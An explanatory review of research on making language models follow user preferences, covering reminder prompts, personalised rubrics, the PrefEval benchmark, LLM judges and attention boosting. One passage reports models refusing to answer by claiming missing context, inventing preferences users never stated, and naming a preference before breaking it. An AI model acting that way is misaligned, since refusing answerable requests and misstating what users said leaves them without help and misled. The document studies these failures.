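# Reminder prompts and personalised rubrics: how to get language models to follow stated user preferences

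## What a reminder and a personalised rubric are

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates its answer from an input text called the prompt. In a chat, the prompt usually contains the whole conversation so far, including any preferences the user mentioned earlier, such as a diet or a budget. Even so, the answer may not reflect them. Two remedies add text to the prompt without changing the model. A reminder is a short instruction to take the user's preference into account. A personalised rubric is an explicit list of criteria for a good answer, ordered or weighted for one particular user.

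A user tells a chatbot that they dislike fish and, after talking about other things, asks which Japanese dish to order. *PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for grading answers with a rubric for one user, gives this as an example of a hard case because many Japanese dishes contain fish and the question doesn't mention it. A model that names the most popular dish will probably name sushi. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark made up of questions like this, where a generic answer would likely go against the user's preference.

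The user's question can reach the model in four forms. In each of them the remark about fish still stands earlier in the conversation.

| Form | The final message |
| --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | Which Japanese dish should I order tonight? |
| Reminder that points back | Which Japanese dish should I order tonight? Please keep to the preference I mentioned earlier. |
| Restatement | Which Japanese dish should I order tonight? I dislike fish. |
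| Personalised rubric | Which Japanese dish should I order tonight? A good answer names a dish without fish (weight 5), picks something most Japanese restaurants serve (2), describes what is in it (2) and settles on one dish (1). |

### Pointing back and restating

The reminder in the table doesn't mention fish. It indicates only that some earlier preference matters here, so the model still has to find the remark and work out what it rules out on a Japanese menu. An experiment with this reminder therefore tests finding and applying the preference together. A restatement puts the dislike of fish right beside the question, so the model only has to apply it. A sentence such as "remember that I dislike fish" is both a reminder and a restatement, so the word "reminder" alone doesn't make clear which of the two a researcher tested.

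Methods similar to restatement are also used outside personalisation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split a full instruction into pieces and give the model one piece per turn. In their "recap" condition, a final turn repeats all the pieces, and in their "snowball" condition, every turn repeats the earlier pieces and adds a new one. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) applies the snowball idea to coding. Each later request opens with a notice that all earlier requirements still hold, followed by a one-line summary of each earlier turn, so the model doesn't have to find those requirements in a growing conversation.

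A test can easily hide the difficulty of choosing which preference to restate. The researcher already knows which preference the question is about and pastes it in. An assistant with several hundred remarks on file has to find the right one. If it pastes in all of them, the model still has to search for the relevant preference, now in a different text.

Unlike a restatement, a rubric also covers what any user would want from the answer. In the simplest version, an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. For example, one answer might recommend salmon nigiri and describe it well, while another recommends katsu curry (a breaded cutlet in curry sauce) without explaining what it is. On the rubric in the table, the nigiri answer scores 5 out of 10 and the katsu answer 8. Without the fish criterion, the nigiri answer scores higher, by 5 to 3. Personalising a rubric means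 changing a general list in this way, by reordering it, reweighting it or adding a criterion that only this user needs.

A rubric can go into the prompt before the model writes, as in the table, or to a model that grades finished answers, as in PREF. A rubric with a line about fish also restates the preference. If such a rubric beats a reminder that only points back to the preference, the gain might come from the weighted criteria or just from having the word "fish" next to the question. Telling these apart requires a third condition that only restates the preference.

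### Where a preference gets lost

Zhao and colleagues name four abilities that a model needs to respect a user's preference, each of which can fail separately: inferring the preference, retrieving it from a long conversation, following it, and knowing without a prompt when to do these things.

Inference matters most when the user never stated the preference. For example, a user might have asked for lunch ideas, rejected the tuna salad and the smoked salmon, and chosen the chicken wrap. A careful reader could infer that they dislike fish, although they never said so. A stated preference removes most of the need for inference, but not all of it. "I dislike fish" leaves unclear whether the user also dislikes prawns or dashi, a stock often made with dried bonito and used in miso soup and many noodle broths.

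Retrieval can fail even when the remark is explicit, because the question and the remark may have no words in common. The NoLiMa benchmark tests this difficulty specifically. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) quotes an example from it in which a long text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Connecting the two requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. Connecting "fish" with "Japanese dish" also requires background knowledge, so a search tool that matches words would miss the link.

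A model can also search competently for the wrong thing. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes a user who said they avoid toll roads and later asked how to map out the route for a trip. The model took this as a question about which planning tool the user liked. It searched the old conversations and found plenty of evidence for a favourite app, but it never searched for limits on the route, although the remark about tolls had appeared in its earlier search results.

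A model can also recall a preference but fail to apply it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) give the example of an assistant that has a user's peanut allergy on file and still recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. In separate sessions, they ask a direct question to check whether the system can recall a preference and make an everyday request to check whether its answer reflects that preference. If the system passes the first test but fails the second, they repeat the everyday request with more help. If pasting in the original passage from the conversation fixes the answer, they classify the problem as a retrieval failure. If only stating the bare preference fixes it ("this user has a pollen allergy"), the model had the passage but could not extract the preference from it. They call this a comprehension failure, which is close to a failure of inference. If the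 answer is still wrong, they classify the problem as an application failure.

Pasting in the bare preference is a form of restatement, and it does slightly more than this scheme allows for. Placing a preference beside a question also signals that the two are related. A model might know the user's preference about fish and be able to avoid fish, yet still treat a question about Japanese food as unrelated. As a side effect, both the reminder and the restatement correct this failure to see relevance.

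A model can also apply a preference where it has no bearing, which is called over-personalisation. Suppose a user who dislikes fish is ordering for a friend who loves mackerel. The dislike is still true and on topic, but it should not decide the order. Selectivity is the ability to tell when a preference should apply and when it should not. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this distinction by keeping the preference and the request fixed and changing only the circumstances, such as who the food is for or what the user can afford. A reminder to keep to the user's preference does not help with selectivity, and it pushes the model towards the wrong dish for the friend.

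The prompt forms can therefore serve as a rough diagnostic. If pointing back to the preference fixes the answer, the model could already find and apply it but didn't do so unprompted. If only restating it works, the model had trouble finding or inferring the preference. If the model still recommends sushi when the same message says "I dislike fish", it has trouble applying the preference.

### Writing an answer and picking one

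Researchers use two kinds of task to test whether a model follows a user's preferences. In a generation task, the model writes its own answer, which someone then compares with the preference. In a selection task, the model chooses among or scores ready-made answers, one of which fits the user. For the fish example, the options could be salmon nigiri, grilled mackerel, eel on rice and chicken katsu curry.

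Selection is easy to mark, but free answers are slow to check by hand, so researchers usually have another language model, an LLM judge, grade them. The judge gives a verdict based on the preference, the question, the answer and a set of grading instructions that define success. Zhao and colleagues have their judge decide separately whether an answer violates the preference, mentions a preference, gets that preference wrong, and helps the user at all. Their instructions allow an answer to include a risky dish if it acknowledges the preference and explains how to avoid the conflict, so "try the ramen, but since you dislike fish, ask about the broth" would pass. For their everyday requests, Feng and colleagues have the judge compare an answer written with the user's history against one written without it, and decide whether the first takes better account of the preference. They also warn that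 a judge may favour long answers or miss subtle cues, which is why researchers compare a sample of verdicts with human ones.

Judging is a kind of selection. The judge is given both the preference and a finished answer, so it doesn't have to find the preference or write an answer. A rubric that makes a model better at scoring answers has therefore improved selection, but whether the same model would then write a better answer has to be tested separately.

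There are good reasons to expect a difference. *RankAlign* (2025) describes the generator-validator gap: a model must settle on one of an enormous number of possible answers when generating, but only has to judge the few it is given when validating. The listed options can also suggest answers the model would have missed. A model that would have written "sushi" by habit sees chicken katsu curry on the list, which contains no fish. A written recommendation can also include several dishes, and a single tuna roll among them is enough to violate the user's preference.

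The options may even reveal the answer. Three of the four dishes above are fish, so a reader who knew nothing about the user might pick the katsu curry as the odd one out. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) warns about such shortcuts, which can let a model answer without seeing the question. Lu and colleagues screen for them by showing a model the request and the candidate replies three times, without the preference or the circumstances. They discard the case if the model picks the preference-following reply more than once.

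*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about imitating historical writers, states that, in general, multiple choice can stand in for writing only if recognising a right answer is about as hard as producing one. Choosing may even be harder. When writing, a model can suggest a familiar dish, whereas choosing may require knowing what is in each of four obscure ones.

Labels in the literature can also mislead. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) has a "generative" setting in which the model writes nothing. The researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each ready-made answer as a continuation of the conversation. This avoids the odd-one-out problem because the model never sees the options together, but the setting still belongs with selection because it scores existing answers.

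### Percentage points, relative gains and chance

If accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, the gain is 10 percentage points. The relative gain is 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40. The same gain in points is a larger relative gain when the starting score is lower. A rise from 5% to 10% is a relative gain of 100%, while a rise from 90% to 95% is a relative gain of less than 6%, even though it halves the number of wrong answers.

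Selection tasks bring in a further complication, since a model can be right by luck. With four options and one correct answer, random guessing scores 25% on average. A model at 25% has shown no sign of using the preference, and the useful range runs from there to 100%. The share of that range which a model has covered is

(accuracy − 25) ÷ 75,

with accuracy in per cent. A score of 40% covers a fifth of the distance and 70% covers three fifths. This also changes how a gain looks. A rise from 30% to 60% seems to double performance, but measured from the chance level it goes from 5 points to 35, which is seven times as much.

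A model can also score below 25%, which is worse than picking at random. If the fish dishes on the list are the popular ones and the model always picks the popular dish, it will be wrong nearly every time.

Generation tasks have no fixed chance level. A model that has not been given a user's preference for avoiding fish still passes whenever the dish it would usually recommend contains none, so the chance level depends on how the researchers chose their questions. A score of 40% on a four-option selection task is 15 percentage points better than guessing. On a generation task, the same score may come almost entirely from following the preference, if answers written without it rarely fit.

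## PrefEval: what one added sentence does

To build PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet draft about 10,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. They then had five models answer the questions without seeing the preferences, and prioritised pairs where the answers often violated the preference. After more rating and a lot of filtering by hand, they kept 1,000 pairs, about 50 for each of 20 everyday topics. In one pair, the user will only drive electric vehicles and asks for a car with both luxury and performance. In another, the user avoids silicones and asks for a makeup primer, which often contains them.

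The models in the study date from 2024 or slightly earlier, so their scores are out of date. The comparison between prompts is still useful because the model, questions and judge stay the same while the prompt changes. The running example is Claude 3 Sonnet, but the reminder's effect varied a great deal between models. Fu and colleagues later reused PrefEval's questions to test PREF.

### How the test works

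Each preference comes in three forms. In the explicit form, the user states it in one sentence. In the choice-based form, the user asks a simpler question on the same subject, gets four suggestions and picks the only one that fits. For example, a user who can't eat spicy food turns down a Mexican, a Thai and an Indian restaurant and picks an Italian bistro. In the persona-driven form, the user talks about something else for four to eight turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and mentions the preference in passing. For example, a school librarian planning a reading event remarks that a bookshop café with gluten-free snacks would be good because of a severe intolerance.

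The benchmark classes the last two forms as implicit. That label suits the restaurant choice better than the librarian's remark, which states the intolerance. The remark is hard to use mainly because it appears in a conversation about books.

The researchers insert unrelated exchanges between the preference and the final question. These exchanges come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Ten inserted turns add about 3,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads), 70 turns about 23,000, and 300 turns about 100,000. Except in experiments about position, the preference comes first and the question last.

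Claude 3 Sonnet also acts as the judge. Its four yes-or-no checks, which the opening section described, combine into four types of error.

| Error type | What the answer does |
| --- | --- |
| Preference-unaware violation | Goes against the preference and mentions no preference at all |
| Preference hallucination violation | Goes against the preference while citing one the user never stated |
| Inconsistency violation | Cites the right preference and goes against it anyway |
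| Unhelpful response | Doesn't go against the preference but gives no real help |

An answer counts as correct if it contains none of these errors, so a generic answer that happens to suit the user passes. An invented preference counts as a hallucination error only if the answer also violates the user's real preference.

The researchers checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 5% of them wrong. In a further check of 100 verdicts per form, people agreed with the final verdict 97% of the time for explicit preferences, 92% for choice-based ones and 96% for persona-driven ones. Claude 3 Sonnet grades its own answers, which is not ideal, but it does so both with and without the reminder, so any general leniency should raise both scores. A subtler bias could favour the reminder, because the judge grades answers more leniently when they acknowledge the preference, and a reminder makes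 a model more likely to open with "since you prefer". This bias could account for a few points, but the reminder's effect is far larger.

### The reminder against heavier methods

The reminder comes right after the question. In it, the user asks the model to consider the earlier discussion and "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference". This refers to the preference without repeating it. It also indicates that the preference is relevant to the question, which is always true in PrefEval.

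With explicit preferences and ten unrelated turns, Claude 3 Sonnet follows the preference in 13.4% of its answers zero-shot and 99.0% with the reminder. Its scores with the reminder range from 95.6% to 100% across all 20 topics. By the diagnostic in the opening section, the model could already find the preference and write an answer that respected it, but it rarely did either without a reminder. Zhao and colleagues call the missing ability proactiveness.

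Zero-shot accuracy across the models falls from roughly 80%, when little or nothing separates the preference from the question, to below 30% by the fifth turn. Even ten turns fit easily within the models' context windows, so running out of room can't explain the drop.

The researchers compared the reminder with three methods that take more work:

- **Self-criticism.** The model writes a zero-shot answer, criticises it in two sentences for how well it followed any stated preferences, and rewrites it.
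- **Worked examples.** Five sample exchanges precede the question. In each, an assistant names a user's preference, works out what it rules out and then answers. For a user with a phobia of insects, it recommends beaches and city walks and steers clear of camping.
- **Retrieval.** A separate, smaller model converts the question and each earlier exchange into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The five exchanges closest to the question go into the prompt.

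These are Claude 3 Sonnet's scores with explicit preferences, in per cent, averaged over the 20 topics.

| Method | 10 turns | 70 turns | 300 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 13.4 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Reminder | 99.0 | 86.8 | 54.9 |
| Self-criticism | 93.3 | 63.1 | 21.6 |
| Worked examples | 79.2 | 34.1 | 25.6 |
| Retrieval | 92.2 | 77.7 | 69.8 |

At ten turns, the reminder alone gives the best results, though it adds only one sentence to the prompt. This is less surprising given that each of the other prompts also contains a reminder. The request for a critique mentions preferences stated earlier in the conversation, the worked examples end with an instruction to consider what the user said before, and the retrieval prompt includes an instruction to follow any relevant preference in the passages. The experiment therefore compares a reminder on its own with a reminder plus other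 material, and at ten turns the other material made the answers worse.

The other prompts probably did worse than the reminder for different reasons. The worked examples put five other people's preferences just before the question, and the prompt has to warn the model not to use them. Self-criticism starts from a zero-shot draft, which is usually wrong, and relies on the model to notice the error. The position of the instruction may also matter, since the plain reminder is the last thing the model reads, whereas the worked examples and the retrieved passages, with their instructions, come before the question. The study doesn't separate these explanations, so it shows that this reminder beat these particular prompts, not that examples or self-criticism do harm in general.

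PrefEval also has a multiple-choice version with four options. With about 3,000 tokens between the preference and the question, the six main models scored between 42% and 74% zero-shot on this version, against roughly 10% to 17% when they had to write the answer. The two sets of results still correlate at 0.73 across models, methods and conversation lengths, and Zhao and colleagues suggest multiple choice as an efficient substitute for the writing task.

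That correlation is probably due largely to how the data were pooled. Longer conversations lower both scores and better prompts raise both, so the scores would move together even if the size of a gain in selection poorly predicted the size of the gain in writing.

A model may also pick the right option because it is the odd one out, without knowing the user's preference. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, introduce RealPref, a newer benchmark with 100 synthetic users and 1,300 preferences. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the options from their selection questions without any conversation history. It picked the right one 56.3% of the time, when chance is 25%. When they offered a single option and asked whether it would suit the user, the model was right 54.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They suspect that questions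 about dislikes cause the high selection score, because the three wrong options share a feature, like the three fish dishes in the opening section. PrefEval also sets three conflicting options against one that fits, so its selection scores are probably somewhat inflated in the same way.

### When the conversation gets longer

The reminder loses 12 points between 10 and 70 turns and another 32 by 300 turns. Retrieval starts lower but loses only 22 points over the whole range, and at 300 turns it leads by 15.

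An explicit preference is one sentence in one turn. If the search finds that turn, retrieval restates the preference in the user's words next to the question, along with four other exchanges. The search may also miss the right turn. Since the retrieval and reminder prompts both tell the model to respect the preference, most of retrieval's 15-point lead probably comes from having the preference close to the question. After 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet could still apply many preferences that it no longer found with a reminder alone.

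A clean restatement would involve no failed searches or irrelevant passages, so it should do at least as well as retrieval at this distance, and perhaps a good deal better. The comparison doesn't include one, so the size of that advantage is a guess. Some later experiments with a "reminder" don't isolate the effect of restatement either. For example, *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tests formatting instructions with a prompt that restates the instruction under a heading in capitals and then ends with a sentence asking the model to remember it, so any gain could come from either part.

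Retrieval's lead also depends on the topic. At 300 turns, it scores 88.5% on hotel questions against the reminder's 42.6%, but 26.3% on dietary questions against the reminder's 45.6%. Retrieval trails on dietary questions even at ten turns, with 63.2% against 98.3%. This may be because the search looks for similar passages. "I prefer not to stay in historic properties" resembles a question about hotels in Rome, but a peanut allergy may not look much like a question about what to take to a party. If the search misses the preference, the prompt presents five useless exchanges as the most relevant ones, which could make the model less likely to use earlier parts of the conversation.

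Retrieving more passages doesn't solve this. When the researchers raised the number from five to ten, the search found the preference more often but the answers didn't improve. They suspect the extra passages acted as another distraction.

The standard set-up is also fairly easy for the model because the preference comes first, whereas real users mention preferences at any point. In a separate test with 100-turn conversations, Zhao and colleagues moved the preference to different positions. Both Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku were markedly less accurate when the preference was near the middle than when it was near the beginning or the end.

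The results for implicit preferences help show which problem each method solves. With persona-driven preferences, Claude 3 Sonnet scores 93.2% at ten turns, 66.1% at 70 and 55.6% at 300 with the reminder, and 79.6%, 65.2% and 65.8% with retrieval. Retrieval again overtakes the reminder in the longest conversations, as one would expect if the main difficulty is finding a remark that the user did make.

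The reminder works less well for choice-based preferences. On dietary questions at ten turns, it scores 63.2%, compared with 98.3% when the user states the same preferences outright. Retrieval scores 64.9%. Copying the restaurant conversation into the prompt shows the model what the user chose, but the model must still work out why. Restating the preference as "I cannot eat spicy food" would supply the reason, so a restatement now gives the model information that a retrieved passage leaves it to infer. *REAR* (2026), which tests a method for steering answers towards a preference as the model writes them, also reports a substantial drop on PrefEval's implicit questions.

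Newer models have changed the conversation length at which retrieval starts to outperform a reminder. Guo and colleagues tested a similar reminder, placed before the question, in conversations of about 142,000 tokens. Users revealed their preferences gradually, through experiences they described over several sessions. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, the reminder, worked examples and retrieval all raised the judge's scores by similar amounts. The reminder added about 35 tokens to the prompt, retrieval about 1,200 and the worked examples about 2,100. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, retrieval already scored higher than the other methods at this length. At 247,000 tokens, it scored higher for the GPT-5 models too. These results come from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little, but the pattern matches the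 older one.

The same study includes preferences that the user never expressed but that follow from others. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may well want similar cleaning products. With a reminder, most of the tested models scored higher on these implied preferences than they did on the original ones without a reminder. The GPT-5 models also improved, but not enough to pass their zero-shot score on the original preferences, which was higher to begin with. A reminder that only refers back to what the user said can therefore prompt some inference as well as recall.

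### Invented preferences and refusals

Most zero-shot failures in PrefEval are "unaware" errors, in which the model recommends something popular without mentioning any preference. The reminder and the other methods remove most of these, but different errors appear in their place.

A model reminded to follow a user's preference may still fail to find it in the conversation. Zhao and colleagues found that prompted models sometimes invented a preference, then gave advice that violated the real one. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer, citing a lack of context about what the user liked. Both errors became more common as conversations grew longer, and retrieval was particularly good at reducing invented preferences.

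The reminder scores 54.9% at 300 turns, but the other 45% includes refusals as well as bad recommendations. A user with a peanut allergy is better off with "I don't have your preferences, could you tell me?" than with a confident recommendation of satay. The benchmark counts both as failures, and it does the same for an answer with useful suggestions if the model first says that it can't recall the preference. The score may therefore understate how well the reminder works in long conversations for someone who mainly wants to avoid harm, though it is about right for someone who has already stated the allergy and doesn't want to repeat it.

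Once the model gets a reminder, it also commits inconsistency violations, in which it names the right preference and then recommends something that breaks it. The model has already found the preference in these cases, so restating it may not help much. Newer research on brainstorming shows a similar problem. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models asked to repeat the original brief at the end of a long exchange did so with 97.3% accuracy, yet some of their final ideas still violated it.

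### Several preferences in one conversation

Real users state more than one preference, and PrefEval tested this case too. Zhao and colleagues spread further preferences on unrelated topics through the conversation, then asked a question about the first one. With the reminder in place, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first preference more often as the number of other preferences rose. The open models Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B showed the same general pattern.

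In conversations of 100 turns, models followed a preference better when the user had earlier stated a conflicting one, such as asking for detailed summaries before asking for concise ones. For three of the four models, a conflicting preference helped more than an unrelated one. The researchers suggest that the extra statement draws attention to the subject, even though it asks for the reverse. In that experiment the tested preference always came after the conflicting one, so the result doesn't show whether a model would stick to an old preference after the user had changed their mind.

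*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark on following constraints over many turns, seems to show the opposite: accuracy drops noticeably each time the user adds constraints. Part of the difference is that PrefEval tests one preference, while SEQUOR requires models to satisfy several constraints at once. If a model meets each of five constraints 90% of the time, independently, it meets all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). So a model could get better at each constraint as more are added and still fail more often overall.

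That arithmetic doesn't explain everything, because SEQUOR's models also did worse when constraints arrived one after another than when they arrived together. Its researchers think the models may have trouble retaining the earlier ones. A list of preferences may make a model pay more attention to preferences in general, but that doesn't mean its answers will be better when they must respect the whole list.

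### The attention account

Zhao and colleagues suspect that attention links several of these results. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Each time it produces a token, it gives every earlier token a score *s* and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) ÷ (sum of exp(*s*ₖ) over all earlier tokens *k*)

Because the total is fixed, each added token leaves less weight for the others. If all scores were equal, a preference of 20 tokens would get 20 ÷ 3,020 of the weight in a conversation with 3,000 other tokens, or about 0.7%. With 100,000 other tokens, it would get 0.02%. Trained models don't spread attention evenly, which is why they can find anything in a long conversation, but added tokens still draw weight away from the preference. The words "my preference" at the end of the prompt may work by raising the scores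 of earlier passages that look like preferences.

The evidence for this comes from fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. The researchers had Mistral 7B answer questions with the reminder and with no unrelated chat in the way. They then inserted up to ten unrelated turns between preference and question, and trained the same model on its own answers. They tested it zero-shot on the one-fifth of topics held back from training. The fine-tuned model did better than the original model had with retrieval, the original's best method. Training with ten inserted turns also carried over to 70-turn conversations much better than training with fewer.

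The model was trained on its own answers, not those of a stronger model, so the training mostly got it to follow preferences without a reminder, which it could already do with one. This supports the earlier reading of the ten-turn result, that the model already had the ability and the reminder got it to use it.

Accuracy also improved on implicit preferences, although all the training examples were explicit. The gains were again smaller for choice-based preferences, where the model has to infer the preference from a choice. With five unrelated turns, accuracy on restaurant questions rose from 1.8% to 55.4% for persona-driven preferences and from 3.6% to 14.3% for choice-based ones. On hotel questions, it rose from 14.8% to 74.1% for persona-driven preferences and from 11.1% to 51.9% for choice-based ones.

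To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers measured the share of its attention to the input that went to the preference. In 100 test examples, this share consistently rose after training, by up to 4.97%. Attention to the rest of the conversation showed no clear pattern.

That makes it plausible that attention contributed to the improvement, but the measurement can't show that it did. It also doesn't explain why the models handle implicit, choice-based preferences worse than explicit ones, because the attention patterns looked much the same when the researchers compared the two in Mistral 7B. A model can presumably attend to the restaurant conversation and still miss what it implies.

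A more direct test is to change the attention weights and see how the answers change. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a constant *B* to the scores of the tokens in an instruction, which multiplies their weight by exp(*B*) before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. In the equal-scores example with 3,000 other tokens, *B* = 2 would raise the preference's share from 0.7% to 4.7%. According to the paper, too large a boost can leave too little attention for other text that the answer needs. In a restaurant question, that could be the name of the city. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) adds a boost only when an instruction's share of attention falls below a target, and reports better adherence in models of several sizes with no loss of ability on the task.

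*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, October 2026) took this further with a control. The experiment adds the same text after two different prompts and measures how much the model's internal state still differs between them. The difference fades with distance *t* roughly as *t*^(−α). In the last layer of Pythia-160m, a very small research model, α is 0.65, so about 64% of the difference survives each doubling of the distance. Moderately boosting attention to the prompt lowers α to 0.48, and 72% survives. A placebo boost of equal strength to a stretch of the following text barely changes α, which is then 0.63. The slower fading therefore comes from extra attention to the prompt rather than from any disturbance of the attention weights.

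The boost can have a large effect on behaviour. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In a model three times the size, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. The main version of the boost grows as the text gets longer, to offset the growing competition, but a constant boost with the same average worked just as well. In eight-turn conversations with the larger model, the share that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to 84% or 91%, depending on the strength of the boost. There were only 32 conversations per condition, so this is only a trend.

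The boosts have drawbacks. The moderate boost raised Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 2.6%, and one twice as strong raised it by 16.1%. The share of the larger Qwen model's outputs that mentioned its instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because the test made the model keep writing after its story had ended.

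Xiang also found that attention weights are a misleading measure of how much a model uses its prompt. Trained models put a lot of weight on the first token and on punctuation-like markers, which carry no information about what the prompt asked for. The rise of up to 4.97% in Mistral 7B is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the boosting experiments are better evidence that attention matters.

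The French result may not carry over to preferences like those in PrefEval. A text that begins in French tends to continue in French, because each new sentence follows French sentences. In Xiang's tests, a simple classifier could still identify the language of the prompt from the generated text alone after 512 tokens, while smaller details of the prompt had become undetectable. A dislike of fish would not show up in 300 turns about other things. Someone also has to mark which words to boost. This is easy for a single standing instruction, but for an assistant with hundreds of stored remarks, it is the same problem as choosing which preference to restate.

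## PrefEval across models: size, family and reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested six models on all 20 topics, and the reminder improved the score of Claude 3 Sonnet, the running example so far, the most. The table shows each model's scores for explicit preferences after ten unrelated turns, in per cent, and its gain from the reminder, in percentage points.

| Family | Model | Zero-shot | Reminder | Gain |
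| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Llama 3 8B | 9.7 | 84.5 | 75 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Llama 3 70B | 12.5 | 45.7 | 33 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 89.6 | 72 |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | 15.2 | 93.4 | 78 |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | Haiku | 15.8 | 91.7 | 76 |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | Sonnet | 13.4 | 99.0 | 86 |

The "8B" in a model's name means it has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size. Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of its Claude 3 models, but Haiku is the smaller and cheaper of the two.

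Without a reminder, all six models score poorly, within 8 points of each other. With the reminder, their scores span more than 50 points, so the models differ mainly in how they respond to the added sentence.

Comparing models from different companies doesn't show why one does better. Mistral 7B beats the slightly larger Llama 3 8B by 5 points, but the two also differ in training data, architecture and instruction tuning. Models in the same family have more in common, so comparing them is a better, though still imperfect, test of size. The larger model gains 6 points more than the smaller one in the Mistral family and 10 points more in the Claude family, but 42 points less in the Llama family.

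### The Llama 3 reversal

With the reminder, Llama 3 70B scores 39 points lower than the 8B model. That gap is too large to be chance, since the standard error of a score near 50% on 1,000 questions is about 1.6 points. The 70B model scores lower on 19 of the 20 topics, including work style, where it gets 22.2% and the 8B model gets 94.4%. The exception is diet, where the 70B model leads by 54.4% to 36.8%.

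The other methods show that the 70B model can follow preferences. These are the two models' percentage scores at ten turns for each way of expressing the preference.

| Method | Explicit: 8B | Explicit: 70B | Choice-based: 8B | Choice-based: 70B | Persona-driven: 8B | Persona-driven: 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 9.7 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Reminder | 84.5 | 45.7 | 67.3 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 21.4 |
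| Self-criticism | 74.0 | 87.0 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 33.0 | 22.1 |
| Worked examples | 46.3 | 49.2 | 22.3 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 |
| Retrieval | 88.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 64.7 |

For explicit preferences, Llama 3 70B reaches 84.6% with retrieval and 87.0% with self-criticism. The self-criticism score is more informative because that method pastes nothing into the prompt, so the model has to find the preference in the conversation, detect that its draft violates it and write a better answer. It usually manages all three. It also does well at choosing between answers. In multiple-choice results that Fu and colleagues credit to PrefEval, the 70B model beats the 8B model with a reminder, 91% to 84%. So the model had the abilities it needed, but the reminder often failed to make it use them when it had to write an answer.

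One possible reason is the wording of the reminder, which asks the model to take into account "our earlier discussion". After ten turns about other things, a model could read that as the most recent exchanges. But the prompt with worked examples ends by asking the model to consider preferences stated earlier in the conversation, which is hard to misread, and Llama 3 70B still scores only 49.2% with it.

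A better explanation is that this model needs a separate step to bring up the preference before it answers. Self-criticism makes it write two sentences about the user's preferences before it answers again, so it restates them in its own words. Retrieval also puts the preference close to the answer. With the reminder or the worked examples, the model has to look back for the preference and answer in a single step. This is a guess from four scores, but asking the model to write down the relevant preference before answering could test it.

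Zhao and colleagues plot the types of error for all six models, but their discussion compares Claude with Mistral and doesn't address the Llama result. The plot separates ignored preferences from invented ones and refusals, but it doesn't explain why the larger model makes more errors. The study also used only one version of each model and one wording of the reminder, so the result could be an accident of phrasing or prompt format.

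The reversal holds for both kinds of implicit preference. With the reminder, the 8B model leads by 67.3% to 49.6% on choice-based preferences and by 57.3% to 21.4% on persona-driven ones. Llama 3 70B is the only one of the six models to do better on choice-based preferences than on explicit ones, though only slightly. Working out a dislike from a user's choice should be harder than reading a plain statement of it, so trouble understanding the preference can't explain the low explicit score. Perhaps a whole exchange about restaurants is easier to notice than one sentence.

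On persona-driven preferences, the 70B model reaches only 22.1% with self-criticism, about the same as with the reminder, presumably because self-criticism doesn't help if the model overlooks the remark when writing the critique. With retrieval it reaches 64.7%, 11 points below the 8B model, even though both use the same search method. But with worked examples, the 70B model is well ahead on both kinds of implicit preference. The larger model is therefore not worse at following preferences in general, and a single pair of models couldn't establish inverse scaling, a steady decline in performance as models grow.

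Among the two Llama and two Mistral models, which implicit form is harder also follows family rather than size. With the reminder at ten turns, both Llama models score lower on persona-driven preferences than on choice-based ones. Both Mistral models score higher on persona-driven preferences, with 72.2% against 68.7% for Mistral 7B and 84.9% against 75.6% for Mixtral.

### Size matters more in longer conversations

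At 70 turns, the conversation is about 23,000 tokens long, which is too long for the Llama 3 models. The other two families show how the effect of size changes with distance. These scores are again percentages for explicit preferences.

| Model | Reminder, 10 turns | Reminder, 70 turns | Retrieval, 10 turns | Retrieval, 70 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 89.6 | 46.2 | 91.0 | 73.0 |
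| Mixtral 8x7B | 93.4 | 80.0 | 90.6 | 70.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.7 | 48.3 | 84.7 | 63.0 |
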